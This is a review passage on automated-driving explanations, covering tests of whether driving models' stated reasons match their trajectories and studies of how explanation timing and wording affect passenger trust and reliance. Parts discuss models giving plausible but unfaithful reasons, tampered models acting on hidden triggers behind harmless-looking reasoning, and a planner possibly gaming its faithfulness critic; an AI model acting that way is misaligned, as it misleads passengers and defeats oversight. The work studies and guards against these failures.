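The 2018 paper that introduced BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with written descriptions and reasons, distinguished two kinds of explanation. Introspective explanations are tied to the network that controls the car, while rationalisations justify the driving after the fact and need no connection to that network. To get introspective explanations, the researchers trained the text generator to give weight to the same parts of the image as the controller.

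This was an improvement, since it stops the text from citing a pedestrian on the left when the controller was using the right side of the image. But it links the two networks only by location. The word "pedestrian" would still come from the text generator, which had learned it from people who watched the videos and guessed at the human driver's reasons. The generator therefore learned to produce reasons that an onlooker finds plausible.

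In 2023, Wayve, a British developer of automated driving, announced LINGO-1, which commented on driving without controlling the car. LINGO-2, announced the following year, used a shared model to produce both language and driving. Many researchers now work on similar designs, known as vision-language-action models, which take in camera images, generate text about the scene, and output a trajectory (the path the car should follow and its timing).

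NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a prominent family of driving models, writes one sentence linking a cause to a manoeuvre, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation. A separate component then generates the trajectory. One example is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane." This sentence is short, contrastive enough to be useful, and about things a passenger can see.

When a system writes its reason before its trajectory, the reason can influence the driving but does not necessarily do so. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that in some designs the text and the trajectory come from the same visual features, and the trajectory does not explicitly depend on the text. In those designs, the order of the outputs does not show whether the reason affected the driving. There is also pressure to shorten the text, because long written reasoning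 is too slow for real-time driving, such as when a car has 1.3 seconds to avoid a pedestrian.

### Whether the text depends on the image

A written reason cannot be faithful if the model would have produced it without images of the road. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) checks for this with DriveBench, a set of tests containing 20,498 question-and-answer pairs. Language models that can process images answer questions about driving scenes with the original images, with damaged images and with no image. Models that rely on the images should do much worse without them.

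The models often continued to produce plausible answers, according to the summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025). Part of the cause is that some questions can be answered correctly without looking at the road. In one widely used set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, "going straight" is the correct answer about 78.6% of the time, so a model could look competent by choosing it every time, even with no camera input. Emergency braking is rare in ordinary driving data, so an average score can hide how a model performs in the cases where a passenger most needs a true reason.

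It is also not enough for an explanation to depend on the image, because a street contains many things that have no effect on the car. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts visible objects into three groups. An object is active if removing it during the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it does not affect the car now but could within half a second by doing something it is able to do. Anything else is a distractor. In the street scene, the pedestrian who has stepped into the lane is active, and another waiting at the kerb is dormant. A car parked down a side street is a distractor, so an explanation that cites it is wrong even though it is based on the image.

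The researchers tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions they built from recorded street scenes. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four of the 13 did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points below the general models they were based on, so training them to drive seems to have reduced their ability to answer questions about causes.

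The test also includes 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, such as one where a light has turned red. The models' scores on the questions had no statistical relationship with the accuracy of their trajectories. When told of a change, most models either overreacted or planned the same path. Developers therefore can't treat good answers about causes as evidence that the car will drive accordingly.

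The labels call for some caution because a language model drafted each scene's causal graph, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the usable ones. No one tested the labels by removing a pedestrian from a real scene to see what the recorded driver would have done. A high score would also show only that a model can identify the causes in a scene, not that it accurately reports the causes of its own decision.

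In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) addressed that question more directly by running the basic test on three driving models: two versions of Alpamayo and a research model called AutoVLA. For each model, they took between 104 and 164 objects that it had named as reasons for its driving, such as a stopped truck, and erased them from every camera view. The editing software also removed shadows and reflections, and the researchers discarded any scene in which traces of the object remained.

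The result for the text was encouraging. Once the object was gone from the image, the new reasons no longer included it, so these models were using the images, at least for the objects they named.

The planned path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason for nudging right. After the key object was erased, its new reason was that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed almost the same. Either explanation would have sounded sensible to a passenger, but they described opposite movements, so at least one was wrong about what the car was going to do.

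### Whether the car follows its own words

In another test, Manalu and colleagues kept the images the same and edited the reasoning a model had generated. They fed the edited reasoning back to the model, which then produced a new trajectory. This part of the study included a fourth model, ORION. If someone replaces "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the path is clear, a model that acts on its reasoning should plan to keep going.

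A model may also react to new wording when the meaning is the same, so the researchers made a paraphrase of each text as a control. The effect of an edit is:

effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrase, original)

D is the average distance between matching points on two planned trajectories. Suppose an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres on average and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres. The changed meaning then accounts for the other 0.6 metres. To judge whether that is a lot, the researchers compared it with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. If blanking them out moved the path by 3 metres, the changed meaning had 20% of that effect.

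Calculated in this way from their results, the effects were:

| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 18% | 19% |

ORION's figures come from a different set of driving scenes, so small differences between it and the other models mean little. AutoVLA's and ORION's paths changed more when the researchers removed the reasoning text than when they changed its meaning. When they rewrote ORION's stated decision so that it recommended something else, the path moved no further than it did for a paraphrase. For these two models, having some reasoning present seems to matter much more than what it recommends.

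Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of the edits. It may have differed from Alpamayo-R1 because its developers gave it extra training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Even so, the strongest edit moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

That standard is demanding, and for safety the car should sometimes not follow the text. If the cameras show a pedestrian in the lane but the text has been changed to "the path ahead is clear", the car should still brake, and a model that always followed its text would not. The weak effects of changing the text weaken the claim that the text explains the driving, but they aren't evidence that the car drives badly.

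They also do not prove that the original reasons were false. The text and the trajectory might both come from the same internal judgement that a pedestrian is in the lane. The text would then report the cause correctly without affecting the trajectory, so editing it would change little, just as changing a car's log after a stop would not release the brakes. To tell an accurate report from a lucky guess, an engineer has to change the judgement or the scene that produced it, which is why tests need edits to the images as well as to the text.

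Chembu and colleagues found that masking Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning had no effect on its driving. This seems to contradict the last row of the table, but the first column of that row suggests how both results could be right. Deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while replacing it with a different decision moved the path noticeably. The model may be able to plan from the images alone when the text is missing, but still give some weight to text that contradicts the images.

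Manalu and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that involved no editing. In cases where a model's reasoning committed it to going left or right, they checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the half expected by chance.

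Some of this may come from using the endpoint of the planned path as the measure. Alpamayo's sentences often describe small movements such as nudging round a truck, and a car that nudges right and then returns to its line could end up on either side. The endpoint is a better test of a full turn at a junction. But a passenger who heard "nudging left" would expect to feel the car move, and across Alpamayo-1.5's cases the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only one centimetre.

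Together with the table, these results show that whether a model's text matches its driving is separate from whether the text influences that driving. AutoVLA's text usually matched the direction of its driving, but changing the text's meaning had little effect. Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence on the path but was a poor guide to its direction. Either model could therefore satisfy a developer who checked only one of these properties. None of the tests covered emergency braking separately. That decision is mostly about speed, so the figures for left and right can't be applied directly to the reason given for a hard stop.

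### Checking the match on the road

Language models have the same problem outside driving. Researchers have tested them by editing the reasoning, as above, or by changing a cue in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models often used a hint in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Such omissions are hard to catch because the remaining steps can look like a complete argument. Manalu and colleagues repeat a caution from this literature against concluding that all of a model's reasoning is false because it leaves out an influence, or that its reasoning is faithful because it passes one test.

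A car could compare its stated reasoning with its planned trajectory while driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that do this and notes that the comparison is difficult in practice because the reasoning usually refers to the scene, as in "yield to the pedestrian at the crosswalk", while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. The monitor needs the crosswalk's location to determine whether the car is yielding. A hard stop should be among the easier cases, since the monitor can compare "stop" with the planned speed.

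Such a monitor would catch a car that announces a stop and keeps going, but not one that brakes for a shadow and generates "braking for a pedestrian", because the words match the movement. *Drive the Thoughts* also cites work on deliberately tampered-with models, which can act on a hidden trigger while writing harmless-looking reasoning. Detecting either kind of false reason requires checking whether there was a pedestrian as well as whether the car braked, for instance by comparing the sentence with the list of objects from a separate perception system.

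Developers can also try to train for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a driving planner trained on about 100,000 scenarios. Its reward gives equal weight to how close the trajectory is to the reference, whether the output keeps to the required format, and whether the reasoning is faithful, as judged by a separate critic model called Pinocchio. This at least rewards a connection between the planner's words and its driving, which a reward for accurate trajectories alone does not.

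The planner may learn to write whatever the critic scores highly. The evaluation also relies on a model, Google's Gemini, and both models might give a fluent explanation a high score even if it isn't the real reason. Developers who train a planner this way should set aside some scenes that the critic never scores, erase the pedestrian from them, and check whether the car still brakes.

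## Which explanations raise trust, and when must they come?

An accurate explanation can still be badly worded for the moment or come too late to help. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested what drivers should hear when a car brakes by itself. Sixty-four university students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, and the car braked for them when debris or a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared. The setup was closer to automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car than to a robotaxi.

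Just before the car braked, one group of students heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The remaining students heard no message. Afterwards, everyone rated the car and their own feelings. The simulator also recorded six measures of driving, such as collisions and missed stop signs.

Students felt best when they heard only the reason. Those who heard a reason, with or without the action, also rated the car higher on words such as "intelligent" and "reliable" (a mean score of 24.3 against 21.4), which Koo and colleagues treat as a sign of trust. But students who heard both the action and the reason were the most anxious, annoyed or frustrated. Koo and colleagues suspect that the longer message was too much to take in while driving.

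Students who heard the longer message drove better, running over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". When the message left out the action, adding the reason made no difference. One explanation Koo and colleagues offer is that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which it didn't control. They recommend giving both the action and the reason when safety is at stake, and the reason alone at other times.

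The evidence for the safety advantage is thin. The other five driving measures showed no significant effect. If the messages had made no difference, at least one of six independent measures would still show a result this strong about 6% of the time. Running over the road edge is also a poor guide to how a driver would respond to a pedestrian. Koo and colleagues state that higher scores for feelings are more positive, but the printed means, 15.57 for the longer message and 11.75 for the reason alone, fit their conclusion only if higher scores are worse.

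### Before the action or after it

All of these messages came before the braking. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) varied the timing in *Look Who's Talking Now*. In a simulator at the University of Michigan, 32 people rode in a car that did all the driving and never asked them to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive.

On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice gave the reason seven seconds before the car acted, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the voice gave the reason within a second after the car acted, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the fourth, the voice gave a reason and asked for permission, and the car acted only if the participant agreed.

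Trust was significantly higher when the car explained its action beforehand than when it explained afterward, gave no explanation, or asked for permission. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, told Thomas in *Are you ready to trust a self-driving car?* that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much." When the researchers averaged trust across the early and late explanations, it was no higher than with no explanation.

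Anxiety and mental effort did not change significantly. Robert found this surprising, because trust usually makes people calmer, but the average anxiety score was only 2.59 out of 7, so there was little anxiety to remove. A 2016 study by Koo's group found that advance messages reduced anxiety, but its participants were driving themselves, with emergency braking as a backup. Du and colleagues think this may explain the different results, since an unexplained stop is more alarming to someone who thought they were in control.

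The experiment used different events for each kind of explanation, a weakness that matters for emergency braking. The early explanations were given for an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while the late ones were given for a police car on the shoulder, a road hazard and a truck that had stopped abruptly. A truck stopping abruptly could well lower trust more than heavy traffic does, so the events may account for part of the difference in trust.

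Earlier studies give some support to the result on timing. In Du and colleagues' summary of that work, Forster and colleagues (2017) found higher trust when speech explained an action in advance. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave the reason only after the car had asked the driver to take over, and trust did not rise significantly. But their participants felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. A late explanation can therefore be worth giving even if it does not raise trust.

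### What fits into 1.3 seconds

The car in the street scene could not have explained its stop seven seconds ahead. At 50 km/h it covers 97 metres in that time, so the pedestrian would still have been hidden behind the van.

A spoken sentence takes too long even if it starts when the brakes come on. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Someone stepped out too close for gentle braking" takes just over three seconds. Without braking, the car would reach the pedestrian in 1.3 seconds. With braking at 5.4 m/s², it stops in 2.6 seconds, before the sentence would end. "Obstacle ahead" takes about a second, so there would be time to say it during braking but not before.

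That leaves the developers with roughly three things they can offer, at different times:

| When | What the people on board get | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| As the brakes come on | A short tone or a light | Tells a supervising driver that the system is braking |
| Once the car has stopped | "Someone stepped out too close for gentle braking" | Gives a passenger the cause she missed |
| When somebody asks | More detail, such as how the car would have braked from 35 metres | Answers the passenger who saw the pedestrian and still wonders |

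Some evidence suggests that the type of tone matters. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, reports a driving study in which people responded faster in a takeover when the warning sounded like an emergency than when it sounded planned. But a takeover requires the driver to act, whereas in the scene with the van the car is already doing the right thing. An alarm could make matters worse there if it made the driver stamp on the accelerator. The tone for emergency braking should probably differ from the one for "take over now".

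A tone also conveys only that the car is braking, the kind of message that was associated with the worst driving in Koo's experiment. This is a reason to explain the cause fairly soon after the tone, but not during the stop. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a simulator study with 39 people, found that drivers preferred more information, but that it might slow their response to hazards.

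Du's result seems most discouraging for the short reason given after the stop. But the main use of that reason is to help someone understand what happened, and a passenger who was reading a message has no other way to find out. Molaei and colleagues' participants had many follow-up questions, so it also makes sense to leave the detail until somebody asks.

Before an emergency, the car can explain only the precautions it is already taking. Suppose it slows to 40 km/h beside the parked vans and says, "Slowing for parked vans". Stopping within 18 metres would then require braking at 3.4 m/s² instead of 5.4. The lower rate is not far above the limit for gentle braking, and the passenger would already know what kind of danger the car was allowing for. None of these experiments tested an early reason for caution followed by a hard stop, but that would be a natural next step from Du's experiment.

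### Which situations call for a reason

Passengers would soon tire of a car that explained every use of the brakes. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 18 people, most of them college students, to watch 38 short driving clips as if they were passengers. After each clip, they rated how necessary an explanation was, from 1 to 10. The average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

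Near-crashes had the strongest link with the need for an explanation, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Whether a clip showed a near-crash therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. Shen and colleagues conclude that an explanation is "highly necessary" in near-crashes, but a correlation this small doesn't support such a strong claim. The correlation was 0.11 for clips where the car slowed down and 0.02 for clips with pedestrians. The researchers think people want an explanation more because something unexpected happens than because the car is slowing.

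People also disagreed a good deal about the same clip. Shen and colleagues report more agreement about emergencies than about ordinary driving, but they base this on a comparison of two clips. Ratings were closest together for a sudden brake and furthest apart for a car gradually speeding up. Aggressive drivers, identified by habits such as speeding, gave scores 18% lower on average than cautious ones. A fixed rule about when to explain would therefore annoy some passengers and give others too little explanation.

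To test whether a car could decide when to explain its braking, the researchers trained a network on 1,103 clips of braking, using five students' ratings of how much each clip needed an explanation. The network predicts from four seconds of video whether to explain. Its predictions were only slightly better than guessing, but they improved when the threshold was high enough to leave only the clips that most clearly needed an explanation. A car hardly needs such a network after a hard stop, because it already has data on how hard it braked.

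*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes a study on a real road in which an experimenter played the part of the automated system. Users wanted explanations in critical and risky traffic but did not want a continuous commentary.

In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 270 people to watch an automated car follow another vehicle, change lanes, or brake in an emergency. Each person saw three simulated videos of 15 to 25 seconds from inside the car, with different styles of explanation in voice and text.

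People who watched the emergency stop were more satisfied with the explanations than people who watched the car follow another vehicle, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale. Satisfaction was 0.24 points higher for lane changes than for following, which did not differ significantly from the result for emergency braking. People may welcome a reason whenever the car does something noticeable, whether or not it is dangerous.

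Two features of the experiment make it weaker evidence about real emergencies. People who watched the emergency stop rated the risk no higher than people who watched the car follow another vehicle, so the video evidently didn't frighten viewers much. The analysis also treated the 810 ratings on each scale as independent, although each person gave three of them, which tends to make differences between the situations look more certain than they are.

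*Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events*, another University of Washington doctoral thesis from 2026, examines the question in six studies. It starts with interviews in which owners of partly automated cars described the information and controls they would expect if the automation failed. A simulator experiment then tested how failures, followed by a single fixed message from the car, affected trust. The thesis concludes that faultless driving and fixed alerts aren't enough to make people's trust match what the car can do, and that the car should initiate communication.

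A survey in the same thesis compared kinds of failure, such as errors in perception and planning. Based on these results, the thesis recommends that a car's response depend on how risky the failure is and on the person's attitude to risk. Passengers' social media posts about their rides suggested that people want the car to respond in unsafe moments as a human driver would, above all by speaking. These posts are a skewed sample because people tend to post about rides that went strikingly well or badly. The last two studies developed new ways for the car to communicate and tested them in a simulator against fixed messages and standard AI responses.

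This research is mostly about cars that fail, rather than cars that brake hard correctly. Passengers can't feel the difference, so the short explanation after a stop has to make clear whether the car failed or braked correctly.

### Soothing words and empty reasons

Jin and colleagues tested whether a car should offer sympathy after braking hard, as a human driver might by saying "Sorry about that, everyone all right?" Their rational explanations gave the action and the reason in neutral language, while their affective ones added soothing, sympathetic words to the same information. In the version they call "no explanation", people still learned the car's status or decision, much as Koo's students did from "Car is braking".

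Compared with that version, neutral reasons lowered people's sense of risk by 0.25 and soothing ones by 0.34 on the five-point scale. The difference between the two was not significant, but soothing reasons improved people's feelings about the ride by 0.18 more than neutral ones. The style of explanation also affected trust, but it did not make people more willing to use an automated car.

The car drove the same way whichever explanation people heard, so the explanations alone lowered their sense of risk. This is welcome when a correct stop frightens a passenger. But if the car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, on a fast road with a lorry close behind, the passenger's first impression of the risk is probably more accurate than her impression after the explanation.

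Satisfaction with the explanation was about the same for all three styles, including the one that gave no reason.

Psychologists have known of something like this since 1978, when Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment conducted at a university copying machine. An experimenter with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people who were about to use the machine. About 60% agreed without being given a reason. When the experimenter gave a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copying machine.

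The empty reason no longer helped when the experimenter had 20 pages. In that case, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when they heard the real reason. The usual interpretation is that people respond to the form of a reason rather than its content until something important is at stake.

In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested explanations in software that recommended meals. They divided 30 people into groups that got real explanations, empty ones or none, and the empty ones seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. With roughly ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Still, it shows why a developer shouldn't take a rise in trust as proof that an explanation is good.

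"The car braked because braking was necessary" and "Safety is our priority" would be as empty as the reason "because I have to make copies" in Langer's study. Langer's result with the 20 pages suggests that a passenger who has just been thrown against her seat belt might notice the emptiness, but a hard stop is not a request for a favour, and she might equally be too shaken to think about it. The experiments by Koo, Du and Jin did not include an empty reason as long as the real one, so they can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of hearing a calm voice give any reason at all.

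### Speech or a picture

An automated car can also explain its actions with pictures. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) compared speech with pictures, though in an unusual setting. They put 41 people who had never driven on a race track into a moving simulator, where an automated car drove laps and taught them how to take the corners.

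One group only watched. A second heard where the car should go, in phrases such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track." A third heard both where the car should go and why, for example that this would widen the next turn and preserve the car's speed. The fourth also heard the reasons, but saw the positions as a green line on the track.

Only the all-speech group complained of being overwhelmed, even though the spoken positions and reasons never overlapped. The green-line group rated its mental effort lowest, at 11.9 against 14.2 for the all-speech group, but with so few people the difference was not significant. Afterwards, the green-line group drove closer to the ideal line, relative to the group that had only watched. The all-speech group showed no significant gain.

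This is probably because a listener who hears "the left edge" still has to work out where that is on the road, while a line on the road already shows the place. In the street scene, a screen could mark where the pedestrian came out from behind the van while a voice gives the reason, so the passenger would not have to work out which of several vans was involved.

Trust did not depend on the type of explanation. It rose during the session by 0.9 on a five-point scale across all groups combined, with no significant difference between those who heard explanations and those who didn't. Watching a car drive well may raise trust more than spoken explanations do.

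People on a race track expect instruction and have chosen to pay attention, so the study is only an indirect guide to a taxi ride. Other work does support dividing the message between voice and screen. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from the Queensland University of Technology, concludes that combining media works best when each carries different information, and that a picture alone is otherwise preferable. But someone looking at a phone could miss a picture, and a supervising driver in the middle of a hard stop should be looking at the road.

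*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), which also varied the medium of the explanations, found that explanations designed around what a driver needs to know about the situation helped people understand what was happening during unexpected events. Trust and acceptance also rose.

### When to speak and when to stay quiet

Someone has to decide when a talking car should stay silent. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) put 41 people in virtual-reality headsets in the front passenger seat of a simulated driverless car, where they sometimes watched the road and sometimes used a phone. On half the rides, a voice announced every event as soon as it began. On the other half, the researchers had decided in advance whether the voice would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing.

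Across six kinds of event, people on average rated the selective voice as less of an interruption (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale) and its timing as more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50). Trust was almost the same (4.96 and 4.95). But people found the selective voice less useful, because they learned nothing when it was silent.

One of the events was close to the scene with the van. A pedestrian entered the road and the car gave way while the participant was watching. The selective voice stayed silent here, on the theory that the participant could see the reason:

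| Rating of the pedestrian event (1 to 7) | Voice spoke at once | Voice stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 4.66 | 4.46 |
| Interrupting | 3.68 | 1.49 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 5.29 | 4.63 |
| Useful | 4.71 | 2.39 |

The differences in interruption and usefulness were significant, but those in appropriateness and trust were not. People who could see the pedestrian still valued hearing about her, and several explained why in their comments. One said that a message about an important event "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and another said that silence removed evidence that the system had detected it. Others did not want a voice describing what they could plainly see through the windscreen.

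This makes the short reason useful in a way that the theory of contrastive explanation doesn't quite cover. A passenger who watched the pedestrian step out knows why a sensible driver would brake, but not whether the car braked for the pedestrian. Although she already knows that someone stepped out, hearing it from the car teaches her something important about the car, provided that the statement accurately reports why it braked.

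People's prior trust in automated cars correlated strongly (0.79) with how much more appropriate they found the selective voice. Those who already trusted the car were comfortable when it stayed silent, while sceptics wanted it to speak. A robotaxi company could let passengers choose how much the car explains, or start new passengers with more explanation and let them reduce it.

When the voice waited 20 seconds to announce a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, people found the message more appropriate than when it came at once, and not significantly less useful. Waiting a few seconds to explain a hard stop should therefore make the explanation only slightly less useful, if at all. But passengers feel a hard stop immediately and may worry until it is explained, which they wouldn't do about a later arrival time they hadn't heard of.

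The experiment didn't test the situation of the passenger in the street scene, who was reading a message when the pedestrian stepped out. It included a pedestrian only for people who were watching the road. The closest event it tested was an emergency vehicle approaching while people were using a phone on and off. Both versions of the voice announced the vehicle immediately, and this event received the highest usefulness ratings, at about 5.9.

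For that event, the message and its timing were the same on both kinds of ride, yet people rated the message as more of an interruption on the selective rides (2.46 against 1.90). The rest of the ride evidently affects how people judge a single message, so differences of half a point are weak evidence. The drop in interruption ratings for the pedestrian event is about four times as large.

### How much the trust scores can tell a developer

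In a survey by Luo and colleagues, 21 of 30 people said they felt uneasy when they couldn't understand what an automated car was doing, and 27 said explanations would make them trust such a car more. Experiments only partly support that prediction. Giving reasons helped in Koo's and Jin's studies, and in Du's when the reasons came early, but it made no difference to trust in the race track study.

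Outside Jin's study, nearly all the participants were young. Koo's participants were under 28, Du's were 27 on average, and the passengers in *When 2Talk* were between 19 and 30. Older people may need slower or louder messages, and a hard stop may alarm them more. Jin's sample was larger and ranged in age from 18 to 70, but those participants watched videos and were at no risk of being hurt.

Another difficulty is that the studies measured trust differently. Koo asked people to rate the car's intelligence and reliability, Du used a standard questionnaire about qualities such as competence and predictability, and Hamid and colleagues asked about confidence in the voice's decision to speak. Even within Du and colleagues' experiment, the results varied somewhat with the measure. Asking permission did no better than silence when people rated their trust, but did much better when they ranked the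 four drives.

Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, found that people rated a car's driving lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical.

These problems carry over into reviews of the field. The Queensland review of 59 articles found that explaining the reason for an action works better than describing the action. It recommends giving the reason before the car acts, but says the best timing needs more study. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) reports that contrastive explanations help understanding most, citing Omeiza's work. That work is an earlier report from the same line of research as the quiz with "why not" captions, so the two should not count as independent confirmation.

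Timing is also hard to study with a questionnaire at the end of a drive. Du's participants rated their trust only after all three events on a drive, so a late explanation might have restored some trust for a minute or two without affecting the final score.

*When Three Share the Ride*, a virtual-reality study of 36 people travelling in groups of three, measured trust more directly. Participants held down a button from when they lost trust until it returned. In automated rides, they held it for 5.6% of the time on calm journeys, but only 2.5% of the time when the car had to get past a roadblock and an overturned vehicle. Questionnaire scores correlated only moderately with button use (−0.41).

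The study did not test explanations, and steering round a visible obstacle feels different from stopping for a hidden one. But the button would work well in an experiment on emergency braking. If passengers pressed it when the car stopped hard, researchers could compare how soon they let go after hearing a real reason, an uninformative explanation of the same length, or no explanation.

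## Do explanations help people rely on the car only when they should?

Most experiments on explanations count a rise in trust as a success. But a supervising driver who trusts the car more may also fail to step in when it makes a mistake. A better goal is appropriate reliance, which means leaving the system in control when it is right and stepping in when it is wrong. Accepting a system's mistake is over-reliance, and overriding a correct decision is under-reliance. Either can cause a crash when a car brakes hard.

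### Why the most trusted explanation can be the least safe

Suppose a supervising driver meets 100 situations, and the car does the right thing in 90 of them. The developer tests three versions of the car. One gives no explanations. Another gives persuasive ones, such as "Adjusting speed for your safety", which sound equally convincing whether the car is right or wrong. The last gives diagnostic ones, such as "Braking for a stopped vehicle ahead", which the driver can compare with the road. All the numbers are invented:

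| | No explanation | Persuasive | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in when the car is wrong (10 cases) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Steps in when the car is right (90 cases) | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| Leaves the car in control (of 100) | 87 | 97 | 87 |
| Makes the right choice (of 100) | 85 | 91 | 93 |
| Trust rating (of 7) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

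The driver trusts the car most, and leaves it in control most often, when he hears the persuasive explanation. But he also lets eight errors pass, compared with six when he hears no explanation and two when he hears the diagnostic one.

Counting the driver's right choices would hide the problem. The persuasive explanation scores 91, against 85 for no explanation, because it prevents eight needless interventions and adds only two missed errors. A driver who never intervened in any of the 100 situations would score 90. Counting how often the driver leaves the car in control is no better. That count is 87 both with no explanation and with the diagnostic one, although the driver misses three times as many errors without an explanation.

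A fairer comparison takes into account how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed error is k times as bad as a needless intervention, the total harm is:

harm = k × missed errors + needless interventions

This gives 6k + 9 for no explanation, 8k + 1 for the persuasive version and 2k + 5 for the diagnostic one. The persuasive version is worse than no explanation if a missed error is more than four times as bad as a needless intervention. That seems likely if the error leads to a crash and the intervention is a tap on the brake. But if the intervention is pressing the accelerator with a pedestrian ahead, it could be at least as bad as a missed error, so a developer should count different kinds of intervention separately.

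Real cars also make errors in far fewer than one in ten situations. Suppose there are 10 errors in 10,000 situations and the driver steps in at the same rates as before. With the diagnostic version, the driver would catch eight errors but intervene needlessly 555 times, compared with 111 times with the persuasive version. The diagnostic version would be better only if a missed error were more than 74 times as bad as a needless intervention. A rate of needless intervention that looks harmless in a laboratory, where errors are frequent, could matter a lot on the road.

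### How researchers measure it

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems. They argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. For example, someone may trust a system simply because it usually agrees with them.

Ten of the studies counted over-reliance and under-reliance roughly as the table does. When a driver leaves a correct car alone, however, this count can't show whether he checked the road or was looking at his phone. Another ten used a method that researchers introduced in 2023. Participants make their own decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. The method ignores cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and produces two scores:

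relative AI reliance = changes to the AI's correct answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct answers the person kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose a car rightly brakes in 20 situations where the driver would have driven on, and he accepts the braking in 15. His relative AI reliance is then 75%. In eight other situations, the car brakes unnecessarily and he would rightly have driven on, but he overrides it only twice, so his relative self-reliance is 25%. Together, these scores suggest that he defers to the car without judging whether it is right.

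The method is hard to use for emergency braking because the driver has no time to make a first decision. Researchers could pause a simulator just before the car acts and ask the driver what he would do, but the pause would warn him that something was about to happen.

The review found mixed evidence on what improves reliance. People relied on the system more appropriately when it made them think before accepting its advice, and when they got a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty, similar examples, or the features that most influenced the output made no clear difference. Explanations based on influential features are closely related to heat maps. Only a few studies support each of these findings, and 20 of the 22 studies tested people with no expertise in the task.

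### A wrong reason for a correct stop

An explanation can be wrong even when the driving is right, for example if the car stops for a pedestrian but reports a cyclist. In the study by Kaufman and Kirsh, 232 people in the United States watched simulated videos of 10 to 30 seconds from inside an automated car. Each person saw nine scenes, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road, in three versions. The driving was identical in all three, but the explanation, which people both heard and read on the dashboard, changed:

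- **Accurate:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car in that situation or take control themselves. The averages were:

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
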